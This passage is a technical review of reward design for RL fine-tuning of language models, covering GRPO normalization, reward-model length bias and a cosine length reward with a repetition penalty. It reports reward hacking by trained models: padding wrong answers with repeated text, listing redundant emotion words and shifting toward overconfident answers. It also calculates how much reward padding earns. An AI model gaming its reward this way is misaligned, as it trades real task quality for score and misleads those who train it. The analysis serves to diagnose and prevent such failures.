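A further test combined a reward model that favors long answers with a reward for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised Llama's reward-model score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. With MO-GRPO the scores were 5.28 and 0.42, almost the same as before training. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for two conflicting goals. MO-GRPO avoided the drift in length, but training achieved very little.

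Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) also used separate normalization in *LongWriter-Zero*, where they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write long texts. They rewarded suitable length, writing quality and format. The format reward included a deduction for repeated content, because a model can easily reach a target length by writing nearly identical paragraphs. To keep length or format from dominating, they normalized each reward within the group and then averaged the three advantages. Writing quality and length control both improved steadily during training. They did not compare this with a plain sum, however, so the results show that the design can work but not how much the normalization contributed.

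### Changing only the denominator

Hu and colleagues keep the weighted sum but change what GRPO divides it by. Their method, CorrGRPO, replaces each covariance in S² with the corresponding correlation, which does not depend on scale. In their example with three terms, the term with a variance of 14.17 then counts no more in the denominator than the other two.

If only one term varies in a group, the new denominator is 1. Small differences then stay small and the weight does not cancel, which solves the problem of tied task rewards. But the balance between terms within a group is the same as in GRPO. For the four answers, CorrGRPO gives advantages of −2.38 for A, +1.43 for B, −1.43 for C and +2.38 for D. These are about twice as large as before, but D is still first and A last. Hu and colleagues confirm in an appendix that each group's update changes only in size, not in direction.

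CorrGRPO nevertheless did well on programming tasks with seven reward terms. On 228 held-out LeetCode problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% after CorrGRPO, 16.2% after GDPO and 15.8% after GRPO. Averaged over four benchmarks, CorrGRPO's lead over GRPO ranged from 0.8 to 4.2 points across four model sizes. Since the direction within each group is unchanged, the gain must come from the size of the updates and how much each group counts relative to the others.

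### Why equal scale is not enough

Separate normalization does change the balance between correctness and style in the example of four answers:

| Answer | Correctness, normalized | Style, normalized | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, short | +1 | −1.34 | −0.34 |
| B: correct, long | +1 | +0.45 | +1.45 |
| C: wrong, short | −1 | −0.45 | −1.45 |
| D: wrong, long, repetitive | −1 | +1.34 | +0.34 |

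GDPO's batch step would rescale these sums without changing their signs or order. The long correct answer now ranks first and the short wrong one last, a clear improvement on GRPO. But D still scores higher than A, because the two differ by 2.68 standard deviations on style and only 2 on correctness.

For A to beat D, correctness needs a weight above 6 with the plain sum, but only above 1.34 after separate normalisation. The designer still has to choose that weight, because normalisation only makes the terms equally influential, regardless of their importance.

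Separate normalisation also leaves the problem of tied task rewards unsolved. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight correct answers, one of which scores 0.01 lower than the rest on an auxiliary term. Before batch normalisation, GDPO gives that answer an advantage of −2.47. In a group with four correct answers that earn the full auxiliary score and four wrong ones that earn nothing, each wrong answer gets only −1.87. A trivial difference in length can therefore give a correct answer a larger penalty than a wrong answer receives.

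Leng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GDPO on a mixture of tasks. Each task had a length reward, and writing also had a quality score. By the end of training, 16% of the mathematics training groups contained only correct answers. Setting the weights of these auxiliary terms to zero raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3. Their own method ignores differences in the auxiliary terms between answers that already have the highest possible task reward.

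A term can also keep its full influence after the model has nearly mastered it. If 95% of answers have the right format, GDPO still scales up the remaining differences, and an answer with better format can outrank a more correct one. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore reduces a term's weight as its average score approaches the maximum. The simplest version multiplies the weight by the fraction of the possible score the model has not yet earned, which would be 0.05 for this format term. Correctness was higher than with GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, although each setting had only one training run.

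### A search agent that did not learn

Verma's experience with his search agent was worse. He tried normalizing its five terms separately within each group. He also calls his method GDPO, but describes it as his own decomposition, distinct from that of Liu and colleagues. None of the four versions matched his earlier design, which combines the terms into one score and makes the side terms depend on correctness:

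| Version | Outcome |
|---|---|
| All five terms normalized separately | failed, no score recorded |
| Terms for search strategy | unstable, crashed |
| Strategy terms that depend on correctness | ran out of memory at about step 213, no learning |
| Terms based on the added value of each search | no learning by about step 250 |

Verma blames correlation between the terms. When the model searches thoroughly, it tends to find supporting passages and answer correctly, but it also scores worse on the cost term. If each term has the same scale, the rewards for correctness and grounding push the model toward thorough searches while the cost term pushes it away from them, and much of the update cancels.

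Normalisation makes the minor terms larger relative to correctness, so a deduction that was small next to the correctness score becomes just as influential. With five uncorrelated terms and equal weights, correctness would account for only a fifth of the variance of the combined advantage. This fits Verma's other diagnosis, that the additional terms diluted the correctness signal. Correlation alone does not explain the failure, because correctness and grounding rise together and should reinforce each other, and the conflict with cost is also present in a plain sum.

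The trial is limited evidence against normalizing terms separately in general. One version ran out of memory, two have no recorded score, and the versions differed in more than how they normalized the terms. But the trial shows a risk in scaling all terms equally by default, because a designer may have made some terms small on purpose.

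## Why answers grow too long

Rescaling a reward term changes how much it counts but not what it rewards. If a style score gives more points to longer text, lowering its weight weakens the incentive to write long answers, but the score still favors them. Some of the growth in length also comes from how the training software averages over tokens rather than from the reward terms, and answers have grown to the maximum length even when correctness was the only reward.

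### Reward models that favor long text

When people compare two answers, they often choose the longer one, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward length itself. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this effect by training 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences. WebGPT has human judgments of long answers to general questions, Stack has votes from a technical forum, and RLCD has dialogues with machine-generated preferences.

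To separate the effect of length from that of other changes, they sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. The average within a bin would rise if answers of the same length got better, but not if answers only got longer and moved to another bin.

| Data | Tokens before | Tokens after PPO | Share of reward gain within bins | Win rate, PPO | Win rate, length-only reward |
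|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates show how often simulated judges, built on OpenAI's models, preferred the trained model to the starting model. The last column gives results when the reward model was replaced with the formula 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest at a target length L of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. Training with this reward, which depends only on length, reproduced almost all of the improvement.

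The judges may also favor long answers, but that does not fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, even though those answers were longer on average (141 tokens) than those of the model trained on length (118 tokens). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. It penalizes repetitive filler, which is improbable under the starting model, so the model had to lengthen its answers with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the win rate of the length-only reward fell from 64% to 51% on RLCD and from 56% to 53% on WebGPT. Many current GRPO runs have no KL penalty and so lack this protection against filler.

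The reward models were the main cause. Within a batch, their scores correlated with answer length at 0.55 to 0.72. A developer can measure this correlation for any reward model, and can also compare rewards before and after training among answers of similar length. If the reward rises overall but hardly rises among answers of similar length, the model has mostly learned to write longer answers.

### Attempts to remove the length bias

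One remedy is to balance the preference data so that the preferred answer is shorter as often as it is longer. On WebGPT, this changed the correlation from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy in predicting human choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

*ODIN* (2024) gave the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and trained the model to keep them separate. Policies trained with this reward model scored better at a given response length, both with PPO and with a second algorithm.

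ODIN assumes that reward rises linearly with length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that it rose steeply among short answers, flattened among longer ones, and in some cases fell slightly among the longest. They trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone, and trained the reward model to match human preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that prediction, alternating between the two every eight steps. The corrected reward model was more accurate on pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, but less accurate on the others and slightly less accurate overall. Zhao and colleagues argue that the overall figure is misleading, because people chose the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs and a reward model can score well on those by relying on length. Answers selected with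 the corrected model, or written by language models trained with it, were less verbose and did better in comparisons that adjust for length. The team did not test it with PPO or GRPO, which optimize harder against a reward model than the methods they used.

Newer reward models can be biased against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. For each question they took a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477 words. A reward model without length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not it was padded. An older model preferred the correct answer much more often when it was padded, while several of the newest preferred it less often. The developers of these newer models had curated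 the training data to remove the preference for long text, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

For their own remedy, they average the reward model's internal activations over padded correct answers, subtract the average over concise ones, and remove the resulting direction from the activations before the model computes a score. This reduced the bias in both the old and the new models without lowering accuracy on the concise answers.

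Scores should probably have some correlation with length, because people sometimes have good reason to prefer a fuller answer. Singhal and colleagues accept that length can reflect how informative an answer is. Their balanced WebGPT data fit this view, since removing the correlation also removed most of the accuracy. However, the reward model may have learned little besides length. Fein and colleagues set a narrower goal, that length should make no difference between equally correct answers. This goal is more defensible, but it is easiest to apply where a program can check correctness. For advice or an explanation, someone still has to decide whether an extra paragraph is useful.

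Reducing answer length can introduce another problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward model's score. Answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Lamparth and colleagues argue that optimization shifted from length to another feature that the reward model scores highly. The penalty may also have contributed more directly, since dropping hedges and qualifications saves tokens. The researchers also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had disappeared without another replacing it. Such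 evidence would have to come from the newly trained policy's answers, because a fixed test set does not show what the policy learns to exploit.

### Scores that do not charge for extra items

A score can favor long answers without measuring length. In *AffectGPT-R1*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the emotions of a person in a video clip, using any words. The reward compared the list with reference words written by people. It grouped synonyms so that "glad" could match "happy", which meant that adding a synonym did not lower the score. Adding a word with a different meaning could raise the score if it matched a reference word. The model learned to write long lists of redundant emotion words.

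The team then multiplied the accuracy score by a factor that falls when the model lists more words (n) than the reference contains (m). The table shows the factor when the model lists six words and the reference contains three, and the accuracy after training with each version.

| Penalty factor when n > m | Factor for n = 6, m = 3 | Accuracy score | Overlong lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 68.39 | yes |
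| log m / log n | 0.61 | 68.05 | no |
| m / n | 0.50 | 67.79 | no |
| 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.25 | 67.44 | no |

All three penalties stopped the long lists and lowered the accuracy score by less than one point. The strictest also made the reward deteriorate during training, so the team recommends the other two. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), the same team's later paper, reports the same results except for a score of 67.60 with the strictest penalty. The real loss in accuracy may be even smaller, because long lists can inflate the score, and some of the 68.39 may come from extra words that happened to be right. The test set has only 532 clips, so differences of a few tenths could also be due to chance.

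The logarithmic penalty, supposedly the mildest, has a flaw when the reference contains a single word. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so according to the published formula, a second word in the answer reduces the reward to zero.

Finding a good reward remained a problem even when several were combined. In a version of the model that wrote out its reasoning before answering, accuracy was 62.52 before reinforcement learning, 63.35 with the accuracy reward alone and 66.49 with a format reward added. It fell to 59.53 when three more rewards were added, which Lian and colleagues attribute to interference between rewards. Most of the fall came with the last reward, another model's judgment of how well the reasoning fit the video. That reward also lowered accuracy when they used it alone.

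A rising number of items per answer is the typical sign of this kind of growth. Deleting near-duplicates from the lists and scoring the answers again would show how many of those items raised the score.

### How GRPO divides by length

The other causes of excess length can lengthen answers even when the score is accurate. After GRPO computes an advantage for each answer, it combines the tokens of all the answers into one update. The original version averages the loss over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so each token's weight is proportional to its answer's advantage divided by that answer's length.

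Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that dividing each answer's loss by its length makes long wrong answers relatively more likely than short ones. With an advantage of −1, training pushes down each token of a 100-token answer with a weight of 0.01, and each token of a 1,000-token answer with a weight of only 0.001. The total weight is the same for both answers, but the model's choice between a short and a long answer often depends on a few tokens, such as the one where it either states a result or writes "wait". At that token, the push against the short wrong answer is ten times as strong. For correct answers, training reinforces the short ones more strongly.

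*On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect at the start of an answer. Suppose all the answers in a group begin with the same words. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so with equal weights their effects on the probabilities of those words would cancel. Dividing by length gives short answers more weight, so the effects no longer cancel, and the short answers determine most of what remains.

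According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), answers therefore grow on average when the model's accuracy is low and shrink when it is high. The paper describes the effect as fairly small in GRPO, where the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance in each step, and larger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. With a composite reward, the total determines the sign of the advantage, so a correct answer with poor auxiliary scores can also receive a negative advantage and be penalized less if it is longer.

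Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a version called Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant such as the maximum length and omits the division by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew at first with both methods, but they kept growing after the reward began to level off only with ordinary GRPO. Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers on the test problems, with about the same accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO makes two changes, the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from the change to the length division.

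Switching from GRPO to PPO does not necessarily avoid the problem. PPO's published formula does not divide the loss by response length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found this division in all five open-source implementations they examined. They suspect that developers carried it over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

Dividing by answer length can also favor answers that are too short. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trained a model to find every object in a crowded image. A good answer with about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while a poor one that stops early may be a tenth as long. Each token of the short answer then counts about ten times as much, and early in training the short answers were also more likely to have a positive advantage. According to the paper's analysis, this pushes the model toward listing fewer objects, and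 dividing by a constant instead removes the bias.

A developer can check for this by recording the lengths of right and wrong answers separately. If the wrong answers keep getting longer while accuracy stays level, dividing by answer length is a likely cause. The developer can test this by repeating the run and dividing by a constant instead.

### Averaging over all tokens

Many newer recipes average over all the tokens in a group or batch. Every token then has the same weight before the advantage is applied, so a long answer has more total influence than a short one. Verma warns that the choice of averaging method, a single line of code, can determine whether a run drifts toward concise or rambling answers, and that many developers make this choice without knowing it.

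Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, show that averaging over all tokens ties the balance between right and wrong answers to their lengths. In an invented group with two right and two wrong answers, the shares of the total weight are:

| Answer | Average per answer first | Average over all tokens | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, 100 tokens | 25% | 5% | 12.5% |
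| right, 300 tokens | 25% | 15% | 37.5% |
| wrong, 600 tokens | 25% | 30% | 18.75% |
| wrong, 1,000 tokens | 25% | 50% | 31.25% |

With the average over all tokens, the wrong answers have 80% of the weight, so the update mostly discourages them and does little to reinforce the right ones. If the right answers were the long ones, the update would mostly reinforce them instead. Averaging over all tokens therefore doesn't consistently favor long or short text. Dr. GRPO has the same imbalance because it also gives every token in a group the same weight.

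Balanced Aggregation, the team's own method, averages over the tokens of the right answers and of the wrong answers separately, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each set. In the example, each side gets half of the weight. The team compared the three methods on two models and two sets of training problems. These are the average accuracies at the end of training:

| Model and training data | Per answer first | All tokens | Balanced |
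|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

The balanced method was best in three of the four cases, mostly by small margins. Averaging over all tokens often reached a good peak accuracy but then lost more accuracy than the other methods. Huang and colleagues attribute this to wrong answers being consistently longer than right ones in their runs. They recommend averaging over all tokens only when lengths vary widely but right and wrong answers are similar in length.

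### Negative rewards and unsolved problems

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Its answers grew longer during training, even though they all failed and received the same reward of −0.5.

One explanation starts with how PPO distributes a reward given at the end of an answer. A setting called λ, usually 0.95, reduces the reward's effect by 5% for each token further from the end, so a token 100 places back receives less than 1% of it. Over a long answer, these effects add up to about 1/(1 − λ), or 20, times the final reward, regardless of the answer's exact length. The software then divides this sum by the number of tokens, T. If the value model predicts zero, a final reward of −0.5 gives an average loss of about 10/T, which is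 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for 10,000. Longer wrong answers therefore have a smaller loss, while the calculation favors short answers when the reward is positive.

Fatemi and colleagues criticize the argument behind Dr. GRPO because the sum over tokens and the number it is divided by both grow with length. They still reach the same conclusion about the direction of the bias, and their own calculation depends on the same division. Without that division, the total would be about the same for every long answer. The two papers therefore mostly describe the same bias in two algorithms.

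Their evidence for the mechanism is weaker than for the growth in answer length. They show that the loss fell as answers became longer, but by their formula it would fall whatever made wrong answers longer. Fontana and colleagues add that in GRPO and its variants, the loss does not reliably indicate progress. A value model that learned to predict −0.5 would also remove the pressure toward longer answers, because nothing would then be worse than expected.

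GRPO behaved differently on unsolved problems. Every answer received the same reward, so all the advantages were zero. Only the KL penalty still affected training, and answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. With a composite reward, the auxiliary terms would still score them differently, as they did in Wang's household simulation, and could make the answers longer or shorter.

By contrast, answers became shorter as accuracy rose when the model was trained with either PPO or GRPO on problems it sometimes solved. These experiments used three sets of four contest problems, with initial success rates from 16% to 37.5%. Plotting length separately for problems the model never solves and those it sometimes solves should show whether failure is causing the growth.

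### When correctness is the only reward

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using only a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Both had already learned to write long reasoning by imitating another model. During PPO training, their reasoning grew until it reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens. More and more answers ran out of tokens before stating a result, and accuracy fell, at some points to almost zero.

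The run shows that answers can grow too long even when training doesn't combine several rewards. A correctness reward does not penalize extra tokens until an answer reaches the length limit, at which point the answer earns no reward. The share of answers over the limit leveled off below 100%, which Yeo and colleagues take as a sign that the limit acts as a hidden length penalty. A reward that varied with length later made the training more stable.

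Correctness may not have caused all of the growth. The team used OpenRLHF, one of the five packages in which Liu, Chen and colleagues found the length division, and did not test whether that code also made answers longer.

The same kind of reward has also made answers shorter. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with GRPO and rewarded only for the outcome gradually stopped reasoning, and its answers shrank to almost nothing. This may be because the audio model could earn the reward without reasoning, which the mathematics models usually could not do.

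### Telling useful reasoning from padding

Wrong answers can be longer on average than right ones without any padding, because harder problems need more reasoning and also lead to more mistakes. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that Fatemi and colleagues studied used an average of 3,518 tokens for correct answers to MATH500 problems and 11,519 for wrong ones. These averages alone are not enough to identify padding. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem removes much of the effect of difficulty.

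Shortening the answers and measuring accuracy again is a better test. Fatemi and colleagues continued PPO training on only eight problems that the model could sometimes solve, with no reward for brevity:

| Benchmark | 1.5B tokens | 1.5B accuracy | 7B tokens | 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 3,718 → 2,041 | 92.9% → 90.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 10,510 → 6,632 | 53.3% → 51.7% |
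| AMC 2023 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 5,674 → 3,220 | 89.4% → 88.1% |
| MMLU-STEM | 2,597 → 821 | 40.6% → 53.1% | 1,093 → 701 | 50.7% → 58.1% |

The paper reports a slight rise in average accuracy, but the rise came entirely from MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Both models became slightly less accurate on all three mathematics benchmarks. Most of the text they dropped was unnecessary, but probably not all of it. The cap of about 4,000 tokens that Li, Lou and colleagues tested reduced accuracy on AIME much more, so the effect on accuracy depends on how answers are shortened as well as by how much.

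Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" do not reliably show that a model's reasoning is useful. DeepSeek-R1-Zero writes them more often than its base model does, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that answers containing such reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

Some of the unnecessary text may have been repetitive loops. The additional training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's MATH500 accuracy from 70% to 81% when the model always chose the most probable next token, a setting that often causes endless repetition. With random sampling, the same training lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 81%.

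## How a reward for length produces repetition

When Yeo and colleagues rewarded only correctness, the length of the model's answers grew uncontrollably, so they made the reward depend on length as well. Accuracy improved, but after enough training the model began to repeat itself to lengthen its answers to hard questions. The paper gives the exact settings, which are enough to calculate how much reward the model could gain by padding.

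### The cosine reward

Under Yeo and colleagues' cosine reward, correct answers always score higher than wrong ones. Among correct answers, shorter ones score higher, which saves computation. Among wrong answers, longer ones score higher, which should encourage the model to keep thinking about problems it would otherwise get wrong. An answer that reaches the length limit receives a fixed penalty.

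Four numbers define the two curves:

| Answer | Reward near zero length | Reward just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | +1 |
| Wrong | −10 | 0 |

The limit was 14,336 tokens and the penalty for reaching it was −10. Between its two endpoints, each curve follows half a cosine wave. If a is the reward at zero length, b the reward at the limit M, and L the length of the answer, then

r(L) = a + (b − a) × (1 − cos(πL/M)) / 2

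The published formula has its last two arguments in the opposite order. Taken literally, it would give 0 to the shortest wrong answers and −10 to the longest. The paper's definitions of the endpoints and its description of the rules both match the version above, which gives these values:

| Share of the limit | Tokens | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 50% | 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
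| 75% | 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| 100% | 14,336 | −10 | −10 |

The curve for wrong answers is ten times as steep as the one for correct answers. Around the midpoint, another 100 tokens raise the reward for a wrong answer by about 0.11 and lower the reward for a correct one by only 0.011.

### What padding earns

Suppose the model pads a wrong answer from a quarter to three quarters of the limit without changing its result. The reward rises from about −8.5 to −1.5, a gain of 7.07 before rounding. The same padding costs a correct answer 0.71. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected change in reward is

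7.07 × (1 − p) − 0.71 × p

This is positive whenever p is below 10/11, or about 91%. The threshold is the same for any two lengths below the limit because the two curves differ only in direction and size.

The gain from padding is largest on the hardest problems. It is 7.1 points on a problem the model never solves, 3.2 on one it solves half the time, and 0.8 on one it solves 80% of the time. On a problem it solves 95% of the time, padding lowers the score by 0.3 points. This fits what Yeo and colleagues saw in training. When accuracy was low, the cosine reward pushed length up more strongly, the model repeated itself more, and they needed a stronger penalty against repetition.

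Learning to solve a hard problem increases the reward more than padding does, but it is much more difficult. At a quarter of the length limit, a correct answer scores 10.4 points more than a wrong one. For a model that never solves a problem, padding alone can add as much reward as raising its success rate at that length from zero to 68%.

The penalty for reaching the length limit discourages padding only near the limit. Growing from 75% to 90% of the limit raises a wrong answer's reward by another 1.2 points, while running into the limit lowers it by almost 10. The extra length therefore raises the expected reward only if it increases the risk of truncation by less than about 12 percentage points. An endless loop receives −10, the same as the shortest wrong answer, so the padding that earns the most reward is a long repetitive passage that ends before the limit.

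A reward for length works as intended if the extra tokens contain new reasoning that leads to the right answer. But when the answer stays wrong, the reward depends only on the number of tokens, so a serious second attempt gets no more reward than a copy of the first.

### Other settings of the same curve

Yeo and colleagues also varied the rewards at the shortest and longest lengths. When the reward for correct answers rose with length from 0 to 10, and wrong answers received 0 at any length below the limit, length grew explosively. They then restored the original curve for wrong answers and compared two rewards for correct ones, which fell with length from 6 to 5 or from 10 to 9. The model wrote longer answers with the smaller reward. The team interprets this as learned risk aversion, since a model that gains less from a correct answer needs to be more confident before it stops.

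The risk of truncation may explain this difference. A correct answer that reaches the length limit loses 15 to 16 points in the first version and 19 to 20 in the second, so long answers are riskier when correct ones earn a higher reward. The padding calculation does not predict the difference, because adding the same amount to every correct answer's reward leaves the gain from padding unchanged.

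The relative steepness of the two curves determines how low the chance of a correct answer must be for padding to raise the expected reward. In Hugging Face's version, the default reward falls with length from 1 to 0.5 for correct answers and rises from −1 to −0.5 for wrong ones. Both curves span half a point, so padding raises the expected reward only when the chance of being correct is below one half. This incentive is much weaker than in the original settings, but it still applies to hard problems.

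*Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) instead keeps the length reward constant beyond a target length. A very short wrong answer gets −1, and a wrong answer of sufficient length gets no bonus. This removes the reward for padding beyond the target, but lengthening a wrong answer that is too short can still increase its reward.

The cosine reward also depends on the length limit, because it is calculated from an answer's length as a share of that limit. A wrong answer of 3,000 tokens earns −5.2 under a limit of 6,144 tokens but −9.0 under one of 14,336. Raising the limit to prevent truncation therefore lowers the reward for wrong answers the model already gives, and the model gains more by lengthening them. Yeo and colleagues found that a model trained with the smaller limit did better than one trained with the larger. They suggest that models need more training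 to make use of a longer limit, but the change in reward could also have contributed.

### Repetition on hard questions

The run in which the model began to repeat itself used the reward settings given above: +2 to +1 for correct answers, −10 to 0 for wrong ones, and −10 for reaching the length limit. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, with the same imitation training as in the correctness-only run. Before reinforcement learning, a model trained this way solved about half of the MATH500 problems and 3.5% of the AIME 2024 problems, so its success rate on most contest problems was far below the 91% threshold.

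As the repetition increased, the model wrote "alternatively," less often. Yeo and colleagues count this word as a rough measure of how often the model switches approach. They conclude that the model was repeating text to lengthen its responses to hard questions instead of learning to solve them.

The word count supports this conclusion but would be weak evidence by itself. In a later experiment, described below, the model wrote "alternatively," more often as its accuracy fell, because it gave up on approaches too quickly. The paper also does not report how much text the model repeated, or include a run that flattens only the curve for wrong answers, which would test the cause more directly. The one version with a flat curve for wrong answers also gave longer correct answers a higher reward. Still, the team's observation of the outputs, the size of the incentive, and the link with low accuracy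 together make a good case that the cosine reward caused the repetition.

The run also had a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. Singhal and colleagues had suggested that such a penalty discourages repetitive filler because the starting model assigns it a low probability. That may hold for the first repetition, but once a passage has begun to loop, the starting model probably also assigns a high probability to further copies, so each one adds little to the penalty. The penalty could therefore be smaller for padding with repeated text than for padding with unusual new text.

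### A penalty on repeated tokens

Yeo and colleagues added a second term that charges the model for repeating any run of 40 tokens. The algorithm works through an answer from left to right:

1. Give every token a repetition reward of zero, and start with an empty list of runs.
2. Take the 40 tokens that begin at the current position.
3. If exactly the same run is already on the list, set the repetition reward of each of these 40 tokens to −0.05.
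4. Add the run to the list, move one token to the right, and return to step 2 until fewer than 40 tokens remain.

The first copy of a passage receives no penalty. A token's penalty is never more than 0.05, even where runs overlap, because step 3 sets the value to −0.05 instead of subtracting another 0.05. If the model writes a 200-token paragraph twice, the penalty for the second copy is 200 × 0.05 = 10 points.

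The algorithm penalizes shorter phrases only if they repeat enough times in a row. If the model writes a ten-token phrase five times, it fills 50 tokens, and the 40-token run starting at token 11 matches the one starting at token 1. The algorithm then penalizes tokens 11 to 50, for a total of 2 points. If the model writes the phrase only four times, the penalty is zero. The algorithm also doesn't penalize restating a paragraph in different words, or copying it with a new word in every stretch of 40 tokens.

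For exact copies, the penalty is at least about 45 times the reward for length. Each token of padding adds at most about 0.0011 to the cosine reward, while the penalty subtracts 0.05 for each repeated token.

With the penalty, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote shorter answers and did better on the benchmarks, but the penalty did not help a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model with three different rewards in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the later conference version of the same paper. After 80 steps, its average accuracy over four benchmarks was 45.1% with correctness alone, 46.9% with the cosine reward, and 46.8% with the cosine reward and the repetition penalty.

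One likely reason is that the larger model had less to gain from padding. It solved about 80% of the MATH500 problems, and at that success rate the calculation above gives a gain of 0.8 points, compared with 3.2 at 50%. Unlike the smaller model, it also started without training on long reasoning, and 80 steps may have been too few for repetition to develop.

### A separate discount factor for each term

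Yeo and colleagues found that the penalty worked better when applied to the repeated tokens than as a single deduction for the whole answer. PPO allows this because it can assign a reward to any token. It then calculates each token's advantage from the rewards at that token and after it, minus the value model's prediction. PPO multiplies a reward that comes l tokens later by γˡ, so a smaller discount factor γ reduces a reward's effect on earlier tokens.

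With a discount factor of 1, a penalty late in the answer counts in full against everything before it. If the model pads an answer with 7,168 repeated tokens, the penalties add up to 358, while the cosine reward always stays between −10 and 10. The full 358 counts against the first sentence of the answer, even if that sentence was a good start.

A lower discount factor, γ, limits this effect. Penalties of 0.05 per token can add up to at most 0.05 / (1 − γ), which is 5 for γ = 0.99 and 50 for γ = 0.999. A lower γ also concentrates the penalty on tokens near the repetition. With γ = 0.99, a token 100 places before a repeated passage receives 37% of the penalty for it, and a token 500 places before receives less than 1%.

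Correctness needs the opposite treatment, because its reward comes only at the end of the answer and has to reach the early steps that made the solution possible. With a discount factor of 0.99, anything more than about 500 tokens from the end would receive almost none of it. The team therefore modified PPO to give each term its own discount factor:

Advantage at token t = Σₗ Σₘ γₘˡ × r(m, t + l) − V(t)

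Here r(m, t + l) is the reward from term m at a position l tokens later, γₘ is that term's discount factor, and V(t) is the value model's prediction. The team compared six combinations in shorter runs:

| Correctness discount | Repetition discount | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | MMLU-Pro-1k | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | – | 3.5% | 50.4% | 32.4% | 20.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 5.0% | 55.7% | 34.5% | 25.7% |
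| 1 | 0.999 | 4.6% | 58.0% | 36.5% | 26.0% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 3.8% | 57.8% | 33.3% | 24.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 2.1% | 53.5% | 30.7% | 19.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 1.7% | 55.2% | 32.0% | 18.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.2% | 47.9% | 25.5% | 15.6% |

Discounting the correctness reward lowered accuracy in almost every comparison, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the model ended up worse than before training on all four benchmarks. The model also wrote "alternatively," more often in this experiment. Yeo and colleagues suggest that only the tokens shortly before a correct answer received much reward, so training undervalued the earlier steps and the model abandoned any approach that did not quickly lead to a correct answer.

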